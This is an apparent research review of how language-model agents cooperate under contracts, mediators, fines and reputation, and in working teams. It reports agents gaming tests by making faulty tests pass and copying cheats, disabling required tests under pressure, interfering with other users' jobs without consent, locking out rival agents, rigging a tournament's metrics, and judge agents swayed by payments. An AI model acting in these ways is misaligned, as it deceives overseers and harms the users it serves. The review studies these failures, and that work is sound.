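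Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Cooperating now earns more than defecting whatever the partner does, and the same is true for any payment above 1 point.

A mediator leaves the payoffs unchanged but gives each player a third option besides cooperating or defecting, which is to delegate the decision to the mediator. Under its published rule, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and if only one delegates, it defects for that player. The table shows what a player earns.

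| Rule and own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism: cooperate | 2 | 0 | – |
| No mechanism: defect | 3 | 1 | – |
| Contract: cooperate | 2 | 2 | – |
| Contract: defect | 1 | 1 | – |
| Mediator: cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediator: defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediator: delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The mediator cooperates only when both players delegate to it, so a player who delegates cannot be exploited. Delegating never earns less than the other choices, and it earns more than they do when the partner also delegates.

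Neither the contract nor the mediator destroys any points. The contract moves 2 points from one player to the other only if somebody defects. Nobody has to decide afterwards whether to spend points on enforcement, so second-order free riding does not arise as it does with peer fines. Agents can still fail to use these tools, because a player gains nothing by signing if the other will reject the contract, or by delegating if the other will defect without delegating.

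### Four mechanisms in four games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested contracts and mediators on language model agents, along with repetition and reputation. They used this prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5
- a trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest and the other whether to share the returns
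- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers keep gaining by undercutting each other's price

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points. With contracts and mediators, every agent proposed a design, the group voted, and the agents then played once under the winning design. With repetition, agents played the same partner repeatedly, while with reputation they changed partners and saw each new partner's record. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

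| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On this scale, 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more gradually replace the others. Without a mechanism, this selection made outcomes worse, as it did within single groups in the calculations by Huynh and colleagues. It helps when a mechanism is in place because the rules make cooperation profitable.

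In theory, selfish players can sustain full cooperation under all of these mechanisms, so the differences come from how the agents used them. A contract or mediator needs only one good proposal, while repetition and reputation require every agent to find a good strategy and trust that its partners have too. In most cases, at least one proposal won approval from every agent in the group. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as profitable as defecting, whatever the other agents did. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator.

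Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so agents gained little from a good reputation. Showing them more history tended to reduce cooperation further. These results suggest that a visible log alone may not be enough to keep agents honest.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. An operator who owns all the agents may not care, but companies whose agents trade with each other would. CoopEval did not include fines, so it does not show whether peer punishment would have done as well.

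### A market with hostile agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) did include fines. Its market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each told in its prompt that it had no loyalty to others and should maximise its own utility. Each agent could produce one of three goods. Producing a unit lowered its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. To gain anything, an agent had to trade with its neighbours, but either side of a trade could take the other's goods and deliver nothing.

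Each of the eight conditions ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the researchers added four scripted agents that always cheated, then raised their number to eight from round 101 and to 16 from round 151. Agents could send messages in every condition.

| Condition | First 50 rounds, no hostile agents | Last 50 rounds, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
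| Cutting and requesting trade links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer fines at 3 to 1 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under the mediator, the average honest agent's utility rose even as hostile agents arrived. Agents delegated 57.8 percent of their trades to the mediator, and no agent cheated in the rest.

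The market with peer fines was already doing worst before the first hostile agent appeared. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free riding, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had bought fines, the market should have earned about as much as it did with messages only, but it earned 41 percent less in the first 50 rounds. Too much punishment would fit this result better. A fine destroys 4 units for every unit spent, so spending about 0.65 units per agent per round would account for the entire gap. Counting the fines and their targets would settle the question.

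Each condition had only one run, on one model, so small differences in the ranking mean little. In later tests of the mediator against attackers that also ran on a language model, honest agents' totals ranged from 1,350 to 1,773, a spread of 423, depending on the attackers' prompt. The gap of 79 between the contracts and messages-only conditions is much smaller than that spread. The gap of 524 between messages only and peer fines is larger, so it is harder to attribute to chance. The mediator's result may be partly due to its prompt, which called delegation "your strongest tool against defection".

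The strongest attack cut honest agents' utility by 13.3 percent. The attackers cited real trades and then insinuated motives nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Ng and Shen conclude that an attack can weaken mediation but not defeat it. They did not test the other conditions against these attackers, so the result doesn't show that mediation resists them better than the alternatives do.

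### Why contracts failed in the market

Contracts ranked first in CoopEval, but in the market they did slightly worse than messages alone and cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. Three differences between the studies probably explain this contrast.

The most important difference may be how much the agents cooperated without a mechanism. CoopEval's agents almost always defected, while the market's agents traded successfully with messages alone, probably because they met the same neighbours repeatedly and could see how each had behaved. Contracts could add little to trades that would have gone through anyway.

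Contracting also took more work in the market, where agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each deal, while CoopEval's agents agreed on one for the whole game. Of the 4,817 contracts the market agents drew up, 723 were rejected and 725 expired without an answer.

Finally, CoopEval's payments were automatic, whereas a trader could break a contract and pay a penalty of 6. Traders broke 21.3 percent of the contracts that came due, though the hostile agents probably broke some of these. The penalty was the same for every contract, so it deterred less as the quantities grew. A penalty for each undelivered unit would avoid this.

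The drop in trades also makes contracts look worse than they were. The number of trades fell by 78 percent, but honest agents' utility fell by only 7 percent, so the average trade must have been worth much more to them.

### Cutting ties with defectors

A single agent can refuse to deal with a defector without the group decision that expulsion needs. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents can do this. After each encounter, agents describe their partner's reputation in words, give it a score from −1 to 1, and decide whether to stay connected. They can also gossip about each other. Ren and colleagues tested 20 GPT-4o mini agents five times in each of three situations.

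| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving programme | Honouring an investment deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The table shows rates of cooperation in the last five rounds. The prompts described ten of the agents as altruistic and ten as self-interested. The 85 percent rate in the energy-saving programme means that 17 of the 20 agents took part, so at least seven of them were self-interested.

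The table suggests that reputations contributed most to RepuNet's success. Ng and Shen credit agents' ability to cut links with defectors, but cooperation collapsed in the groups without RepuNet, even though their networks also changed as agents interacted. Reputations may have helped agents choose whom to cut off, or reminded them to protect their own standing. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90 percent of it was positive and so didn't warn agents about defectors.

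The market is a more direct test of cutting ties. Honest agents earned 1,105 when they could see reputation scores and 1,352 when they could also change their links. This could explain why reputation worked so poorly in CoopEval, where the software assigned partners at random and agents could not avoid a known defector. The evidence is tentative because each condition was run only once, but it would be inexpensive to follow up.

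### What a contract cannot cover

A contract can only refer to things that somebody can check. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limits what any set of rules can achieve with selfish agents. Suppose cooperating in the small prisoner's dilemma means writing software. If the contract records only whether the agent delivered something, careful and careless work earn the same payment, so a selfish agent will work carelessly to save effort.

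Their general argument goes as follows. Let ω stand for the situation the agents are in, and M for the rules, or mechanism. W*(ω) is the highest total the group could earn in that situation. W(M, ω) is the highest total it can earn in an equilibrium, meaning an outcome that no selfish agent would gain by leaving alone. The cooperation gap is the average difference:

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)]

Rules that don't distinguish between two situations must treat both alike, even if the best action differs. Huang and colleagues assume that every available mechanism has a positive probability of facing situations in which no equilibrium reaches the best total payoff. The equilibrium total falls short in those situations and never exceeds the best total in others, so the average shortfall must be positive.

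The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They also softened the claim, from "no realistic mechanism" in the first version to "no common mechanism" in a later abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. How much the result matters in practice depends on how often contracts fail to cover important behaviour.

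To find out what happens when it does, they gave agents a hidden choice between high and low effort. The table shows how often pairs of agents reached the best joint outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, averaged over GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B.

| Contract | Told to maximise own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 100% |
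| Written but not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced by software | 39% | 87% | 100% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents usually cooperated, but often with low effort. They fell about 60 percentage points short of the best outcome. In a version without hidden effort, they fell 16 points short, a difference that could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers need to build agents that care about others' welfare.

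In the middle column, agents whose prompts did not tell them to be selfish did almost as well as altruistic ones once they had a written agreement, even an unenforced one. Hidden effort is therefore most worrying when agents are told to pursue their own side's interests, as they might be when they represent competing companies. The results in the right-hand column are less informative than they look, because the altruistic agents were told to seek the outcome that the table measures. Huang and colleagues also warn that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse in a group of altruistic ones.

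Agents can also write bad contracts when a good one is possible. In a fishing game with predictable regrowth, groups with contracts enforced by software gained less in total than groups with no contract (p = 0.019). The agents often set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12.2 percent of the rounds in which a contract was clearly inefficient. An operator should therefore give contracts an expiry date, or simulate them before the agents sign.

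### Finding an honest party

Peer punishment needs members who can see what others did and software that deducts the fines. Contracts and mediators are more demanding because they need a party that all sides trust to check what happened and carry out the terms. A mediator must also be able to act for every agent that delegates to it. Software can fill this role well when the terms are simple, as in CoopEval and the market. The earlier experiments with refused actions and a dishonest host show how effective such a party can be and how much damage it can do if it cheats.

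Many agreements are too vague for a program to judge. Huang and colleagues used a language model to translate each agreement into code, but had no measure of whether the code matched what the agents had agreed. An operator might instead ask a language model to judge compliance directly, but that judge may be open to influence.

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 public goods games. In each game, five agents played 15 rounds, and one of them, the leader, could fine the others. In some versions, members could also offer the leader payments. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the member who made it. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the leader, free riders who offered a payment received fines 70 to 81 percent lower than those who didn't. Even leaders instructed to put the group's earnings first reduced the average fine from 2.3 points to 0.7.

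Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders showed no such leniency, and members running on that model hardly ever offered payments. But these leaders often fined too heavily, which reduced the gains from cooperation.

Publishing the record of offers and fines did not solve the problem. Baltaji and Varshney added a scripted free rider that offered the leader one point per round. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, the free rider lowered earnings by 15 to 19 percent when the record was private and by 20 to 26 percent when it was public. Some of that loss was the free rider's missing contribution, but the other members also contributed less. Under most leaders, members themselves offered more payments when the record was public, perhaps because they could see that paying worked.

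The members in these games chose whether to offer a payment, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. An operator can better isolate the effect of an offer on a prospective judge by copying a run just before a decision and adding an offer to one copy. If the judgments differ, the model should not serve as judge, or the software should block payments to it.

Peer punishment may still be useful where no program can check the work and no judge is reliable. Agents that work together might notice careless work that a contract does not cover, and a free rider would have to win over several colleagues instead of one leader. None of these experiments tested peer fines on hidden effort.

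## Applying sanctions in teams of agents that do real work

In the games and markets described so far, a program computed what each agent earned and deducted any fines. Agents that write software or book appointments together usually have no earnings to deduct from. Teammates or the operator can reject a piece of work, report misconduct or take away a role, but nobody specifies how much worse off this leaves the agent. A rejection works as a sanction only if the agent does worse, by whatever standard it acts on, than it would have done by following the rules. Few studies of working teams check this, and most of the remedies that worked in those studies were not penalties.

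### Cheating that spread through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test checked for.

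In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

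Vaid then varied what the record showed about a cheat. The figures below come from separate experiments with the same model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |
| An empty record | 6% |

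Most agents also copied a cheat that the software had marked as rejected. But behavior depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### What a rejection cost the cheater

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. This is weak evidence against sanctions, because cheaters lost almost nothing when the software rejected their work. Correct code failed the faulty test, so the software rejected honest work too. An agent that expects rejection either way has no reason to prefer honesty, just as fines that fall equally on everyone do not deter free riding. When the software accepted cheats and rejected correct code, cheaters got the better label, much as if high contributors had been fined. The AI reviewer could have accepted correct code, which may be one reason fewer agents copied the cheats it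 rejected.

The label also had no stated consequence, such as lost points or fewer tasks. Vaid measured how onlookers behaved after a teammate was rejected, so the experiments don't show whether the rejected agent would have stopped cheating.

The audit line comes closest to a sanction because it mentions a penalty, though not its size. But it also included a notice that the acceptance no longer counted, and either part could have reduced the copying. Showing agents the line with and without the penalty wording would separate their effects.

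Another possibility is that agents copied rejected cheats because the record contained code that passed the test. Labelling a cheat as rejected leaves its code available to copy. Deleting the code might prevent this, and Vaid proposes testing that. Early warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the cheat had been marked as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning. Operators should therefore run hidden tests before marking any work as accepted.

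### A penalty compared with plain feedback

A search found only one comparison in software work that included an explicit penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents that shared a code repository and earned points for passing tests. The agents always had a harmless way to help each other, but they sometimes did favours by changing a file without review, and some of these changes broke the software of an absent third team.

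| Version | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Report of errors and recently edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Report of the exact change that caused the errors | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The last column multiplies the other two. The penalty halved the harm, but it also made agents less helpful. Reports without a penalty reduced harm almost as much, and agents helped each other more often. An agent that is penalized also learns that it has done harm, so much of the penalty's effect could come from that information. Each version had only 20 runs on one model, so the differences between 17, 18 and 21 percent mean little. An operator could test the effect of the penalty alone by sending every agent the same report and deducting points from only half of them.

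### Taking away a role

No study in the search removed agents from a working team for misconduct and compared the team's results with those of a team that kept them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that cheating can even lead a system to route more tasks to the agents that cheat. An operator who assigns work by test scores may therefore be giving more of it to cheaters.

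The closest experiment on removal is a token game in *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026). Three agents had to pool enough resources to reach a threshold, and after a failed round a rule could eliminate one of them. The rule picked the poorest agent, the richest, a random one or the loser of a vote, or it spared everyone until the end. Changing only this rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points in each of seven models. Sparing everyone until the end was safest for six of the seven. None of the rules specifically targeted agents that gave too little, so the game provides little evidence about deterrence. It does illustrate a drawback of removal, which is that the group loses the eliminated agent's resources.

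Replacing an agent can help even if the threat of replacement doesn't deter cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Starting a new conversation thus removed most of the earlier cheat's influence.

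### Safety checks that nobody was assigned

Even when no agent cheats, a team can produce worse work than one agent alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*.

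In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

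Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, with about 30 runs per model and version. Some resembled sanctions a working team could use: letting reviewers send code back until they were satisfied, or requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. Neither reliably closed the gap, nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, especially if the manager also wrote a document of the safety requirements.

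| Version | Gain over the ordinary team, in points | Gain left after accounting for checks and fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The last column comes from a regression that controls for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. These behaviours explain most of the advantage of a single agent or a safety lead. The document seems to work by making the coders more cautious instead.

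The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the lead and document together help. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but only observed the checking. The language model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each program's final score, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on quotations. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16 percent of the single agent's advantage, and a safety lead without a document helped very little. All the agents were Claude models.

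### How far this resembles second-order free riding

The coders' behaviour resembles second-order free riding because everyone would benefit from a check that each coder can leave to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this behaviour diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies.

The comparison is only an analogy. The coders had no individual earnings, so they gained nothing measurable by skipping a check, unlike members of a public goods game who leave the punishing to others. Many may have stayed within the subtask the manager gave them, which is often what an operator wants. Appointing a safety lead also helped, even though no one paid the lead or penalized the others. An appointed punisher in the public goods game would still have to pay for every fine.

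The analogy would be closer if checking used up time or tokens that an agent needed for its own task. An operator could test this by varying how much time or how many tokens a check takes. If agents checked less as checks used more of either, even with a named lead, the operator would have to compensate them for checking as well as assign it.

More checking can lower a team's output. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put a disruptive agent into teams of four that played a cooking game. Teammates named the culprit in at least 88 percent of runs, whichever kind of disruption it caused. The culprit's instructions kept it from reforming, so teams recovered by working around it. But in teams without a disruptive member, a prompt that pressed agents to identify who was causing problems cut output by 37.5 percent.

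A named lead may also give in to pressure from teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that frontier models pass at least 93 percent of tests on reporting misconduct. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to disable a required software test in 22 percent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 percent when four or more backed the request. An operator should therefore enforce the most important checks in software, so that teammates cannot talk the lead out of them.

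### When each user has their own agent

The coders worked for the same client, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different users but drew on one resource. It compared teams with one agent per user to a single coordinator serving all users. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could send each other messages.

| Shared resource and measure | Coordinator | One agent per user | Team with a remedy |
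|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, using a lead who ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a lead and a stated order of priority |
| Clinic calendar, urgent patients booked and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3%, with stricter booking instructions |

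None of these remedies penalised anyone. Many agents also did nothing, which was a major problem with the token budget that fines for taking too much would not have addressed. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

Agents on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to an AI judge. Paliskara and colleagues do not link this interference to any offence by the other agent, although it resembles peer punishment. Runs with interference usually scored higher than runs without it, perhaps because it freed tokens for more valuable jobs.

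Teams whose lead could give advice but not punish still outperformed teams without a lead on the token budget. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. The main thing missing from teams without a lead was an agreed set of priorities.

A lead helped much less when the problem was unread messages. In a fourth environment, agents arranged group orders and trips, and often paid before reading a teammate's request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 45.5 percent of runs with no changes to the setup and in 47.4 percent when only a lead could pay. Software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 percent.

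### A tournament on the winner's terms

Sometimes no division of work can satisfy every user. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. They did not know about each other at first. Many assumed that the others were sabotaging them and responded by stopping their processes or locking their accounts. A lockout lets one agent remove a rival from its role, and the agent that acts first can win whether or not it is in the right.

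Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though some agents first locked out the others and later reversed the lockout. Runs with two older models mostly ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a tournament that compared the performance of their programs. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust looked for metrics that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won the tournament, and the other two agents abandoned their own users' instructions.

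These agents created an institution and obeyed it with no penalty for disobeying, which is encouraging. But the losers' consent did not make the contest fair, and the losers' users had no say. Anthropic only observed the tournament, so there is no comparison with an imposed rule. An operator who allows such contests should set the measures independently of the competing agents and ask the users before an agent abandons its task.

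### Assigning responsibility before adding penalties

The only direct evidence on penalties in working teams comes from Vaid's audit line and the harm penalty tested by Choudhury and colleagues, and both also gave agents new information. The results with safety leads, priorities and booking instructions are about assigned responsibility, so they don't show that agents will respond to the threat of losing something.

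Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, varied enforcement in a simulated workflow where a file must not leave an organisation without permission. Software that checked the file's original permissions stopped every violation. It blocked the planning agent in 51 runs, and the agent still finished the task safely in 44 of them. As in the simulated town, the software prevented violations rather than punishing them. Only one agent made decisions in these runs, so they provide no evidence about how teammates respond to a sanction.

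For now, an operator has better reason to make someone responsible for checking the finished work, tell agents what harm they caused and block clear violations than to add penalties. The operator could test this by running the same team with a safety lead, with a stated penalty for unsafe work, with both and with neither, giving all four versions the same feedback. If the penalty alone improved the finished work as much as the lead did, across several models, there would be no reason to assign responsibility before trying penalties.

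## Ruling out artefacts of the prompt, the model and the training data

Many experiments with agents borrow a game from studies of people and compare the agents' results with the human ones. Agents can match the human result because the prompt steered them towards it, or because the model's training data described the experiment. They can also fail to match it because of a detail in the prompt's wording. An experimenter who tests only one model may mistake that model's behaviour for a property of agents in general.

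### Changing the prompt but not the rules

Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark includes a library of variations on the standard set-up. Each variation changes one feature, and the researcher then compares the agents' behaviour with their behaviour under the standard prompt.

| Kind of change | Examples | Comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Same information, presented differently | Persona written as a table, history told as a story, two actions listed in the opposite order | 8 of 71 |
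| Different content or conditions | Selfish persona, moral wording, an instruction to reason step by step, shorter memory | 56 of 111 |

Shifts of the second kind are often reasonable, since an agent told to be selfish ought to behave differently. Shifts of the first kind are rarer but can be just as large. The reordering that lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points was among the 8, and it lowered another model's by 40 points. Phi-3 agents agreed on a shared name for an object in 90 percent of runs when the persona was written as a sentence, but they stopped agreeing when it appeared as a table.

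Failures to replicate can depend just as much on the prompt. Llama-3.1 agents never agreed on a name under the standard prompt, but always did when given a selfish persona.

The figure of 8 in 71 probably understates how much presentation matters. Most of the changed prompts had only ten runs per model, and correcting for so many tests makes moderate shifts hard to detect.

Larger models can be just as sensitive. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Each agent's persona described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, and was written either as plain prose or as a bulleted list. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini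 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have missed the problem. Changing how the prompt presented the history of play had little effect on GPT-5.2.

Checks on a sanctioning institution should test whether its effect survives such changes. A new wording might raise contributions by five tokens both with and without fines, which would leave the effect of the fines unchanged. Bin Tareaf reports how the changes affected cooperation and contributions, but not how they altered the effect of adding fines. Teo comes closer by testing the same sanction under four names, and contributions were lower with the sanction under nearly all of them. An operator can make the same comparison by running every wording with and without the institution. Ye and colleagues suggest more thorough checks for claims that will guide decisions than for exploratory ones, so claims used to choose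 an institution would need the more thorough checks.

### What the models have already read

Language models' training data include descriptions of the public goods game, its theory and its best-known results. An agent might contribute under a punishment rule because those texts describe people doing so. Its contributions would look the same as if the threat of a fine had deterred it from free-riding.

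Models often recognise these games. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) examined 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent models read the agents' instructions and tried to infer what each study was about. They succeeded in 65.2 percent of cases overall, and in about 91 percent for public goods and common-pool resource games.

Agents can behave differently when they recognise the theory being tested. One of the simulations tested whether agents follow the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, and the prompt told each agent who was whose friend or enemy. Some agents named the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out these relationships from conversation, the share of groups that followed the rule fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent. The redesign also gave agents more chance to interact, but adding interaction alone made almost no difference.

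### The dispute over the naming game

The best-known argument about this problem concerns the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each pick a name for an object and earn points if the names match. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) that whole populations settle on one name, although each agent sees only its own recent encounters.

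Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents could be repeating their training data. When they gave the prompt to 14 models, most identified the coordination game and the best move after a match, which is to repeat the same choice. The experiment therefore did not show whether the agents had developed a convention or recalled that players in such games develop one.

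*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that recalled knowledge would not produce the original results. When asked, all the models tested described the game as having a single partner. If agents had stuck to their first successful name, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed. A small group of agents committed to a new name could also overturn an established convention, which would not happen if agents were following a fixed script. The paper adds that a model can recognise a game without relying on recalled knowledge of it.

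The reply makes a good case that the agents responded to one another, but training may still determine which name they agree on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which interaction amplified the models' existing preferences. Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

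The defence is weaker for experiments on punishment. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly because no name is better than another, so the literature contains no right answer for an agent to copy. The literature on public goods games does contain specific answers, namely that selfish players should contribute nothing and that people contribute more when they can punish. The researchers concede that prior knowledge may spoil tests of the ultimatum game, a bargaining game in which most models' explanations attributed their choices to published work.

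Recall of training data is a more serious worry for experiments that match the human result than for those that contradict it. The small models tested by Bin Tareaf and Teo often contributed less when they could fine each other, so they were evidently not copying the human finding that fines raise contributions. They could still have been copying something else, such as advice to cooperate or the theoretical prediction.

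### Making the published result unprofitable

Changing a game's payoffs is a better check for memorisation than asking models what they recognise. If the published behaviour is no longer the best choice, agents should change what they do unless they are relying on memory. Bin Tareaf did this for four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the new payoffs made cooperation the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B agents cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of last rounds, as players in the original game tend to do, although defecting no longer gained them anything.

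The most informative version used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so rejecting a low offer means giving up points to punish the proposer. People usually reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points after a rejection and therefore gained by rejecting any offer below 40. An agent relying on a memorised human threshold would still accept 33 or 37 points, even though it would get 40 by rejecting.

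Only offers between 30 and 40 points can distinguish the two explanations. Most models received no such offers at first, because the proposers ran on the same model and did not make them. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposers with a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, each repeated 20 times.

| Response when rejection began to pay 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved the threshold to where the payoffs required | 1 |
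| Moved it part of the way | 2 |
| Moved it the wrong way | 2 |
| Did not move it | 3 |
| Adopted a threshold near the human one | 1 |
| Showed no clear threshold | 3 |

Only R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, succeeded. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when rejecting it would have earned 40. A model's average rejection rate would not have revealed these differences. The models' answers when asked whether they recognised the game did not predict how they played.

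The result is a reason for caution about small models, but it does not show how current models behave. It is also weak evidence that training in reasoning makes agents follow the payoffs, because the sample included only one reasoning model.

### The missing check on punishment

A search found no experiment that applied this check to fines in a public goods game. Bin Tareaf describes altered payoffs for the other games but not for the version with punishment. Wu and colleagues varied the cost of punishing an unfair split, which tests whether agents respond to that cost, but punishing unfairness remained the familiar response at every cost. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier until contributing harmed the group, but the agents that kept contributing had a written instruction to do so.

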